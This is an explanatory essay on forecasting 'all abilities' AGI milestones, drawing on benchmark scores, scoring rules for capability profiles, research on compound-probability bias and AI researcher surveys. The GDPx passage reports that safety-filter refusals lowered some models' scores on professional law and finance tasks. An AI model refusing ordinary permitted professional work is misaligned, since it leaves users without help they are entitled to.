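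Even when progress is this smooth, some kinds of work can lag well behind others. Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The best models were gaining between 7.9 and 10 points a year, so the 19-point gap represents roughly two years of progress. The legal figure is based on only 600 ratings, but the next-lowest job family, life, physical and social science, is at 54.8%, still about a year and a half behind. These conversions to years are rough because each family's rate pools older and newer models.

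The 69% for repair work covers only the parts of that work that can be done in writing, which also shows how the choice of tasks limits the study. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and they left out purely physical activities. Each prompt had to contain all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. They couldn't open files, use other software, or discuss the task with a colleague.

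That selection removes many of the abilities most likely to arrive last. The study is good evidence that AI is improving at a similar pace across a wide range of written work, and Mertens and colleagues don't claim more than that. For a milestone that requires only written work, it suggests that AI might meet the "any" and "all" definitions within a few years of each other. If the list also includes housework, we can't tell from the study when the last ability will arrive.

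It also gives a reason to be careful with the delay formula. It estimates that the length of task models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's four months. But when longer tasks are barely harder, a small rise in the success rate lengthens the time horizon a lot, so the researchers prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. Applying their 2.7 months to METR's 50-fold gap would combine a doubling time from a flat curve with a ratio from a steep one, and would give a delay of only 15 months.

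### Does one general ability explain the scores?

If a single underlying ability drove all AI performance, a breakthrough in any area would tend to improve the weakest ability too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such an ability with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that explains the most variation between models. This sum, called the first component, captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive, so models that do well on science questions also tend to do well on programming, puzzles and games.

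A second component was borderline significant. It was high for models that are good at working as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The remaining components looked like noise. Many models hadn't taken every test, and the analysis filled in each missing score from the five most similar models, which may make models look more alike than they are.

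In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank in other categories almost as well as in the same category. But Epoch AI warns that data covering many years inflate these correlations. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, even if two models from 2026 have different strengths.

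Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world there is one ability, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't also become exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence for the contingent world.

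In a deep world, progress in mathematics is evidence about when AI will be able to do chores, as with the correlated arrival dates in the previous section. In a contingent world, the last ability arrives only after somebody has paid to develop it, so a conjunctive milestone, which requires every ability, could be delayed for a long time by one that few customers want.

A model's abilities can be uneven whether or not scores on different tests are correlated across models. Suppose three models score 90, 94 and 98 on mathematics and 2, 4 and 6 on robotics. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, even though every model is far better at mathematics than at robotics. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has.

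*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that the AI systems it assessed had profiles of broadly similar shape but different overall levels across eight estimated abilities. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest, while planning actions, instrumental reasoning and keeping track of objects were among the weakest. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also describes the profile of current systems as highly uneven. If most systems are weak in the same places, requiring all the abilities in a single system shouldn't add much delay.

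### One model on several hard tests

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, shows how much the scores of one model can vary. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, collected these results:

| Test | What it involves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | Unfamiliar interactive puzzles | 100.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard | The same puzzles | 70.3% |
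| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 95.8% |
| Ember-0 | Robotics | 41% |
| GDPx, alignment tasks | Respecting permissions and privacy during professional work | 37.6% |

Many of the users that thezvi quotes describe a similar contrast. They praise the model on very hard mathematics and complain about its judgment.

A percentage score is a share of the points on one test, and it doesn't show where people would score. Astra's results therefore don't show that it is 41% of the way to human level in robotics, or that it has fully reached human level on puzzles. On the original OSWorld, a system that scored 73% would match the people who took the test, despite falling 27 points short of full marks. Some scales also don't start at zero. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes a test of factual recall that runs from −100 to +100, on which the best model scored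 54.

Equal percentage-point gains also represent different amounts of progress. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating scores to general capability. Scores rise quickly in the middle of the curve and slowly near the ends. On a standard logistic curve from 0 to 100%, going from 89% to 99% takes about six times as much improvement in capability as going from 50% to 60%.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The first two rows of the table show the same model on the same puzzles, but its scores differ by almost 30 points because the harnesses differ. That model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% and 62.7% with the same two harnesses, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A forecasting question with the condition "scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3" would resolve Yes or No depending on which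 harness counts.

A model can also score low for reasons other than inability. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in November 2026, covers eleven professional domains such as chip design, finance and law. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% at launch. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) adds that every model scored zero in law and only one scored above zero in finance. But SemiAnalysis thinks that safety filters lowered some leading models' scores, and GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first when the three affected domains are left out. A refusal scores zero, as a failure does, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability a milestone requires.

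*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer Astra leads GDPx overall but does badly at software engineering. Programming is usually one of AI's strongest areas, so even a list of "easy" components can include one that a particular leading model fails.

### Are the gaps closing?

Some weak areas are improving quickly. Computer-use scores have risen, and Astra's 41% on Ember-0 is about double the previous best of 20%. But the weakest ability in 2025 will probably improve and the next weakest will take its place, so one weak ability catching up is poor evidence that profiles are becoming more even. New benchmarks, in contrast, tend to make profiles look more uneven. Researchers have little reason to publish a test that current models already pass, so there will always be recent tests with low scores.

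Growth rates would be better evidence, but they are mixed. In METR's 2025 figures, the time horizon for computer use grew about as fast as the one for software, so the ratio between them stayed roughly constant. The time horizon for driving grew much more slowly. With software doubling every four months and driving every twenty, the ratio of software's time horizon to driving's grows about fivefold a year. In the MIT study, most kinds of written work improved at a similar pace.

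AI abilities are probably still uneven, though the weakest areas are changing. Confidence in this can be fairly high, since METR's time horizons, the MIT ratings and OpenAI's internal figures all show some abilities at least a year behind others. Nobody has yet established whether the unevenness is shrinking or growing overall, so confidence about the trend should be low. Settling it would take repeated measurements on the same tasks, with human scores for comparison, in the areas where AI is worst.

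Under the strictest definitions of AGI, the gaps are also likely to be longer than the one to two years in these three sources, since none of them covers nursing or housework.

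## How scoring rules turn a profile of abilities into one verdict

Even after measuring all of a system's abilities, evaluators need a rule for combining the results to decide whether it has reached a milestone. The best-known rule that produces a number comes from *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's, and give each system a score from 0 to 100%.

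### The ten-domain AGI score

The score covers ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, each worth 10 points. Psychologists developed the model from more than a century of statistical work on cognitive tests.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
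| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Working memory means holding information in mind during a task. Long-term memory storage means keeping it afterwards, such as remembering an address the day after someone mentions it. Retrieval covers how fluently and accurately a system produces what it knows, so made-up facts lower that score.

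In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models. The project has therefore published no score for any 2026 model, and GPT-5's zero for memory storage may not apply to its successors.

The total is an average of ten equally weighted domains, so it is compensatory. GPT-5's six-point gain in mathematics counted as much as a six-point gain in memory would have. But no domain can earn more than 10 points, so the requirement for 100% is conjunctive, and a system meets it only with full marks in all ten. The cap also rules out what happened in the invented profile at the start, where a 180 in mathematics lifted the average above 100 despite the low score for chores.

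A pass mark slightly below 100% combines the two. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) forecast when a company will publicly release a model that scores above 95%. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, puts the chance at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Such a model could get just over half marks in memory storage if it were perfect in the other nine domains, but it couldn't get less than half marks in any domain.

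The equal weights are also a choice. If memory storage made up half the total and the other nine domains shared the rest, GPT-5 would score 32%. If memory storage were left out, it would score 63%. Aguilera Briones credits the definition with taking its domains from a theory that the definition's proponents can't revise, but objects that they can still choose the weights and how to combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. The weights would make no difference under an "all" rule, because a zero in any listed domain means failure.

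### From the strongest domain to the weakest

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. The alternative is a generalized mean, a family of formulas with one adjustable number, the exponent p. To calculate it, raise each score to the power p, average the results, and raise that average to the power 1/p:

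((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and then inverts the result. For scores of 90 and 10, the reciprocals are 1/90 and 1/10, their average is 1/18, and the harmonic mean is 18. The weak score dominates because small numbers have large reciprocals. The formula doesn't work at p = 0 because 1/p is undefined, but as p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the scores, here √(90 × 10) = 30.

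As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the weakest score, which is the only one that matters to an "all" milestone. Fourati doesn't cover the opposite limit, where p rises towards plus infinity and the result approaches the strongest score, the only one that matters to an "any" milestone.

| Exponent p | Result | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-5, exact | GPT-5, as Fourati reports it |
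|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus infinity | Strongest score | 90 | 100 | – |
| 1 | Average | 50 | 57 | 58 |
| 0.5 | Between average and geometric mean | 40 | 49 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus infinity | Weakest score | 10 | 0 | – |

The same model can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 100, depending on the exponent. The averages differ by one point because Fourati gives GPT-5's published total as 58%. The difference at p = 0 has another cause, explained below.

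Averaging the results over all exponents from −1 to 1 gives a single overall score of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. This average is the area under the curve of scores against exponents, divided by the width of the range.

"At least k" rules are not generalized means. An "at least six of ten" rule depends only on the sixth-highest domain score, which is 40% for GPT-5. Raising GPT-5's five best domains to 100% would raise its average but leave that 40% unchanged. A counting rule ignores some weaknesses, rather than controlling how much strengths can make up for them as a generalized mean does.

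### Why the geometric mean is 16 instead of zero

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, should be exactly zero. Fourati reports 16 instead because he raises any score below one millionth to one millionth, so that the formula still works when a score is zero.

The effect of the one-millionth floor depends on the scale. The main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, which gives a geometric mean of about 10. An appendix uses scores from 0 to 1, which makes the floor a hundred times higher relative to full marks and gives a geometric mean equivalent to about 16 out of 100. The figure in the published table matches the appendix. The text beside the table describes GPT-5's geometric mean as near zero, which is closer to the true value than the table's figure.

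Other floors give other answers. These use the published profile, which averages 57:

| Floor, as a share of full marks | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 49 |
| 1 in 100 | 39 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 24 |
| 1 in a million (0–1 scale) | 15 |
| 1 in 100 million (0–100 scale) | 10 |
| 1 in a trillion | 4 |
| No floor | 0 |

Fourati suggests treating the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect, but the tests behind these scores are far too coarse to detect a millionth. Each domain is scored in whole points out of 10, so the lowest score above zero is 1 in 10. A floor at that level would give a geometric mean of 49. The score of 16 mostly reflects an arbitrary constant, so it isn't a valid basis for comparing GPT-5 with anything else.

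The headline figure of 24 depends much less on the floor. Without one it would be about 22, because nearly all of it comes from positive exponents, where a single zero lowers the score less. The figure does depend on the range of exponents. Without a floor, a system with a zero in any domain scores zero at every exponent of zero or below, so including more of those exponents lowers the average. GPT-5 would then get about 44 over the range from 0 to 1, about 22 from −1 to 1, and about 11 from −3 to 1. Fourati chose −1 to 1 as a moderate range that penalizes weaknesses without letting one of them decide the score. That is a reasonable preference, but a different range can halve or double the result.

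A strict measure also exaggerates progress at the bottom of the scale. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except for a 30% score on memory storage. The average rises from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean rises from 15 to 54. Most of that increase comes from memory no longer scoring zero, since a score of 10%, the lowest above zero, would already raise the geometric mean to 49. A grader's choice between 0% and 10% for a faint sign of memory would then affect the geometric mean more than any later improvement in memory.

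The choice of tests can also distort the verdict. When Fourati applies the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 67, close to its average of 72. It looks far more balanced than GPT-5 partly because none of the 17 benchmarks checks whether a model remembers anything from one session to the next. On the same benchmarks, GPT-5.1 averages 58 but has a harmonic mean of only 11, mainly because it scores 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems on which most well-educated adults would presumably also score close to zero. Strict rules make sense only if a human-level system ought to pass every test on the list.

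### Does ARC-AGI-2 support the stricter score?

Fourati cites ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, as outside support for the figure of 24. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on it and GPT-5 High about 10%, both closer to 24 than to 58. Similarly, GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a difficult reasoning benchmark, close to its 7 on the stricter measure.

This was weak evidence even at the time, because it covered only two models and two hand-picked benchmarks, and plenty of other benchmarks would have matched the average better. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat ARC-type puzzles as part of on-the-spot reasoning, which is one of their ten domains. There is no obvious reason a score in that domain should equal a summary of all ten, especially one that depends so heavily on memory.

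Later ARC-AGI-2 scores cast doubt on the agreement between the two measures. Gemini 3 Pro already had 31.1% in the table of benchmarks that Fourati used, and the Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 85.0% in April 2026. If GPT-5.5 still had no long-term memory storage, it could score at most 38 on the stricter measure, even with full marks in the other nine domains. That is less than half its ARC-AGI-2 result. Nobody has published its domain scores, so its memory may have improved too. But developers can clearly raise a puzzle score very quickly, and such a score is a poor check on whether a system's abilities are balanced.

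There is a case for a stricter measure even without this support. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a 90% total and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. On the stricter measure, such a system would score about 38 if its other nine domains were perfect. Both papers acknowledge that the average can mislead, but Hendrycks and colleagues would address this by publishing all ten numbers, while the other paper proposes a different formula.

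### "Most tasks" and "all ten" at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has used both a counting rule and a stricter test, three years apart. Its Levels of AGI framework, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out in *Position*, rates a system by its minimum performance over most tasks, so a "Competent AGI" may be much better or worse than the median skilled adult on the rest. For each task, the framework compares the system only with people who have the relevant skill, so it compares English writing only with that of adults fluent in English.

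In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that leading language models were already Competent at short essays and simple coding but below that level at most tasks, so they rated the models one level lower, as "Emerging AGI". They expected uneven performance and recommended that developers document it. Their rule is an "at least k" rule, because a system must reach a level at most tasks to earn that rating, but they don't specify k. If "most" means just over half, a system could be very bad at nearly half of all cognitive tasks and still qualify. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* is somewhat less vague because it makes "the majority of human cognitive task domains" one grade of generality and all domains the next.

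The 2026 framework from Burnell and colleagues looks for weaknesses instead. It reports the percentage of people that a system outperforms in each of ten cognitive faculties, and doesn't combine them into a total. The framework describes three hypothetical profiles:

- A system below the human median in one or more faculties has significant weaknesses.
- A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations.
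- A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range, though the framework calls for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from that.

The second profile is the obvious candidate for a milestone that requires every ability, though Burnell and colleagues don't declare it to be AGI. If people's scores in the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten. But people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the share would be one in eleven. Either way, most people would fail a test that may sound like "better than the typical person".

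The rule's strictness also depends on how tasks are grouped into categories. Burnell and colleagues say that the simplest way to score a faculty would be to combine the results of all the tasks within it. A system with excellent eyesight and poor hearing could then score above the median in perception. Strengths would offset weaknesses within a faculty but not between faculties. GPT-5's AGI score also combines results within each category. Its 7 out of 10 for reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback, and its 6 for auditory processing includes zeros for rhythm and musical judgment. If every subtest had to be perfect, GPT-5 would pass only two categories: mathematics, and reading and writing.

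No AI system has a full profile under the newer framework yet, because many of the tests don't exist. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the tests for metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026 they launched a hackathon on Kaggle, an online platform for data science competitions, to help fill those gaps. Until good tests exist for those four faculties, an "all ten" milestone can't resolve, even if some system could already meet it. A "most" milestone could, in principle, resolve without those tests.

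### Can tools make up for a weak ability?

The argument over scoring rules is partly about how work gets done. Suppose a job consists of many separate tasks, each of which uses a single ability. If the scores are success rates and every ability comes up equally often, the average is the share of tasks the system completes, so strengths make up for weaknesses. If every task instead needs all the abilities in turn, the chance of success is the product of the scores, as in a series system, and a system that scores zero on any ability completes nothing. The geometric mean is the n-th root of that product, where n is the number of abilities.

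Those who favour strict rules think general intelligence resembles the second kind of job. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst parts, and Khoja and Hiscott write that a full system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. Fourati adds evidence from psychology that limits on working memory and processing speed hold back people's reasoning. But few people combine excellent mathematics with a complete inability to retain anything new, so studies of ordinary people are weak evidence about a system that does.

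A system can score zero on one ability and still be useful. GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage by this definition, yet METR estimated that it succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person over two hours. It can keep everything it needs for such a task in its context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a way of using one ability to hide the lack of another. They argue that it is expensive and breaks down when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

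Other weaknesses look easier to get around. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description instead of the image, enough to put them ahead of most people. A separate program that described images well could fill much of that gap. They also report that the startup Sesame AI had better voice models than the largest AI companies, and that Anthropic's models made up facts less often than GPT-5 did. A combination of systems could have had a more even profile than GPT-5 alone, but it would still have scored zero on memory storage if no system could supply that ability. These comparisons date from October 2025.

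A tool that tests well on its own may work less well inside the whole system. Suppose a task has two independent steps, and a model succeeds at the first 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time. It then completes the task 9% of the time. A tool that raises the second step to 80% brings that to 72%, if the tool works as well on the model's output as it did in its own tests. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns against assuming this, because good evidence for each part isn't necessarily good evidence for the combination. One of his examples is legal research software that looks up documents before it answers. Vendors advertised such tools as free of made-up content, but a later evaluation found made-up content in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

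Whether tools should count depends on what the milestone is for. To predict what AI will do at work, it makes sense to test the system that companies would use. Burnell and colleagues also recommend this, partly because the model and its tools are becoming hard to separate. But they point out that a test of memory for historical events stops measuring memory once the system can search the internet. They also say that people in the comparison group should have the same tools. If tools are allowed, a milestone that requires every ability on a list could arrive years earlier, because only weaknesses that no tool can make up for would still delay it.

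On the evidence so far, a rule that lets any strength offset any weakness is too generous, and a rule that gives GPT-5 a score of zero is too harsh for most practical purposes. It is still unclear where between them the right rule lies. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects performance on real tasks.

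## How people estimate compound events: experiments and surveys of AI researchers

Unlike scoring rules, which judge existing systems, surveys of AI experts ask about future ones, and they usually ask for the date of a whole compound milestone at once. Someone who names a year for "every task" has to combine estimates for thousands of abilities in their head. Psychologists have found that people make predictable mistakes even when they combine much simpler events, such as draws of marbles from a bag.

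### Bets on marbles

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on a simple event and a gamble on a compound of several events. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe the gambles in their 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty*. In the compound gambles, the player draws marbles repeatedly, putting each one back before drawing again.

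| Gamble | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people chose to bet on seven reds in a row rather than on the single draw, although seven in a row was slightly less likely to win. When the alternative was at least one red in seven draws, they preferred the single draw, which was again the worse bet. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates for a compound event are biased towards the probability of its components, so they overestimate the chance that all of the components happen and underestimate the chance that at least one does.

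Tversky and Kahneman explain this as anchoring. People start from the 90% chance for one draw and lower it too little. They expected people to make the same error outside the laboratory, by overestimating the chance that a project will succeed when every step has to work, and underestimating the chance that a reactor will break down when the failure of any one of its many parts is enough.

The gambles differ by only two percentage points, so these choices show the direction of the error but give little information about its size. If the same error affects AI forecasts, someone who gives each of four independent abilities an 80% chance of arriving by a given date will overestimate the chance of having all four, which is 41%, and someone who gives each a 20% chance will underestimate the chance of having at least one, which is 59%. Forecasters will then date the "all" milestone too early and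 the "any" milestone too late, and so underestimate the gap between them.

But most AI abilities, unlike draws of marbles, aren't independent. If the abilities all arrive together or not at all, an estimate close to the component probabilities is about right. So estimating this way, which loses money in bets on marbles, might lead to smaller errors in AI forecasting, at least for abilities that share the same causes.

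Professional forecasters make a related mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group at a forecasting congress to estimate the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the US and the Soviet Union the following year. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a higher probability on average, even though its event required both the invasion and the break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

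### What happens when people see the parts

People's estimates can change when a definition lists ten abilities instead of saying "every task", even if both descriptions cover the same event. Tversky and Koehler's support theory (1994) explains this by proposing that people judge how likely an event is by how much evidence its description brings to mind. A more detailed description usually brings more to mind.

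In one study, people estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the US had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. When natural causes were split into three categories, the average estimates were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. Naming heart disease and cancer raised the total by 15 percentage points.

Listing the parts of an "any" milestone should make it seem more likely, because each part is a different way to succeed. For an "all" milestone, the effect depends on what the list brings to mind. The milestone stays unmet if the robot can't do housework, if the software can't manage a team, or if it can't remember what happened a few days ago. Someone who considers these possibilities one at a time will probably think failure more likely than someone who just reads "every task".

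Detailed lists could therefore correct the errors that Bar-Hillel found. They could also overcorrect, because the estimate of 73% isn't necessarily closer to the truth than 58%. The experiment shows that the two descriptions produce inconsistent answers, but finding out which is better requires outside data on deaths, and no comparable data exist yet for AGI.

### When multiplying goes too far

By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is an August 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each hurdle, Trump's overall chance came to about 2%, but he won the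 nomination.

Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong. The way people choose the probability for each step is a better reason to doubt it. The probability for the fourth step should assume that the first three have succeeded. A candidate who has passed three steps is probably stronger than people thought, so the fourth step should get a higher probability than it would have at the start.

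The same applies to a list of AI abilities. Suppose each of four abilities has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030. If the first arrives, the chance of the second might rise to 88%. If both arrive, the chance of the third might rise to 92%, and if all three arrive, the chance of the fourth might rise to 95%. Multiplying 80%, 88%, 92% and 95% gives a 62% chance that all four arrive by 2030, compared with 41% if 80% is used for each.

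Yudkowsky also thinks people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, which matters more as the list of required abilities gets longer. If ten abilities each have a 99% chance once the earlier ones have arrived, the chance of all ten is about 90%. A cautious forecaster who gives each ability 90% instead gets about 35% for all ten.

His remaining objection is that an event can often happen without some of the steps. This is a serious problem for a story about how AGI will come about, because a breakthrough that everyone considered essential may turn out to be unnecessary. The objection doesn't apply to an "all" question, because its written criteria allow no substitutes.

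Yudkowsky's and Bar-Hillel's accounts are compatible because they describe different ways of estimating. People who guess the probability of the whole event tend to overestimate the chance that all its parts will occur, while people who multiply a long list of cautious guesses tend to underestimate it. Forecasts of conjunctive milestones can therefore err in either direction.

### Every task, or every occupation

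The best evidence on how AI researchers judge conjunctive milestones comes from the AI Impacts surveys, because they include questions about two milestones that sound almost the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to beat human workers at every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) requires them to do so at every occupation. Both questions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

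AI Impacts put the HLMI question to some participants and the FAOL question to others, 1,714 and 774 people in 2023. The assignment was random, so the two groups should have had similar views about AI. These are the years by which each round gave a 50% chance:

| Round | Researchers surveyed | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | After 2121 | Over 60 years |
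| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The FAOL entry for 2016 is only a lower limit, based on a remark by Grace and colleagues that the FAOL date was more than sixty years after the HLMI date in all three earlier rounds. The HLMI date for 2022 was originally 2059, and small changes to the data cleaning later moved it by a year.

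AI Impacts collected the answers for its 2024 round in December of that year and published them in September 2026, so they don't reflect anything that happened in between. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the round, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the dates in the table. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts used to find participants.

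The disagreement between the two groups hasn't shrunk since 2022 relative to the length of the waits they forecast. The expected wait for FAOL was 3.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times as long in 2023, and 4.1 times as long in 2024. The gap in years fell from 104 to 56 over that period as both dates moved closer to the present.

### Why the gap is puzzling

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. FAOL should then arrive no later than HLMI, yet researchers expect it decades later. As with the break in diplomatic relations, respondents gave the lower probability to the milestone that looks easier to meet.

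thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out how strange the two dates look side by side. Taken literally, they describe two human generations in which machines do AI research better and more cheaply than people do, and still can't take over some occupation. It's hard to think of an occupation that would hold out for so long against researchers like that.

No respondent answered both questions, so none contradicted themselves. People could also dispute whether machines that could do every task could do every occupation. A nurse's job may be more than the sum of its tasks, since somebody has to notice which task needs doing next, though noticing could count as a task too. Grace and colleagues accept that the relationship is debatable, but they still call the result surprising.

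### How large the gap is in the raw answers

Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. To get the published dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, and found where the average reached 50%. So 2047 is not the typical researcher's answer, and the averaging might explain part of the gap.

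Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyses the individual answers from the 2023 round. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The table shows the median years from the first group, along with the corresponding FAOL figures from the 2016 round, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

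| Median years until | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, asked in 2023 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| FAOL, asked in 2023 | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| FAOL, asked in 2016 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

The gap is clear before any averaging, at 20 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 70 for full automation of labor (FAOL). It is just as clear among the people who gave probabilities for fixed years. Their median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, while their median chance of FAOL within 50 years was only 10%.

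Averaging the respondents' forecasts pushes the dates for high probabilities much later, especially for FAOL. In the published figures, HLMI reaches a 10% chance in 2027 and FAOL in 2037. When Adamczewski reran the original method, HLMI reached a 20% chance in 2031 and an 80% chance in 2110, while FAOL reached a 20% chance in 2051 and an 80% chance in 2843. Some respondents think FAOL is centuries away or will never happen, and their answers hold the average down until long after most respondents consider it nearly certain.

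Opinion about FAOL is also polarised. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski finds one large group of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near one, so an average of 50% around that time reflects neither large group's view.

The form of the question matters too, though much less than the choice between tasks and occupations. In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away among respondents asked for years and 34 years away among those asked for probabilities. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

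### Candidate explanations

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they suggest several possible causes. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. FAOL respondents might have allowed for a war or a collapse that stops research.

The allowance for disruption would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. In Adamczewski's rerun, HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2110 and FAOL has a 50% chance. If the two milestones were the same event, respondents would have to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption that prevents it, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. A disruption that only delayed research would have to be even more likely. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but 37.5% seems high for a group average, so disruption probably explains only part of the gap.

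Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" and desk work when they read "tasks". The FAOL group named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and their answers give this idea only limited support. The largest category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, health care with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. Health care involves a lot of physical work, but the top five categories don't include plumbers or builders. Computer scientists may have named computer jobs so often because they think their own work is especially hard to automate.

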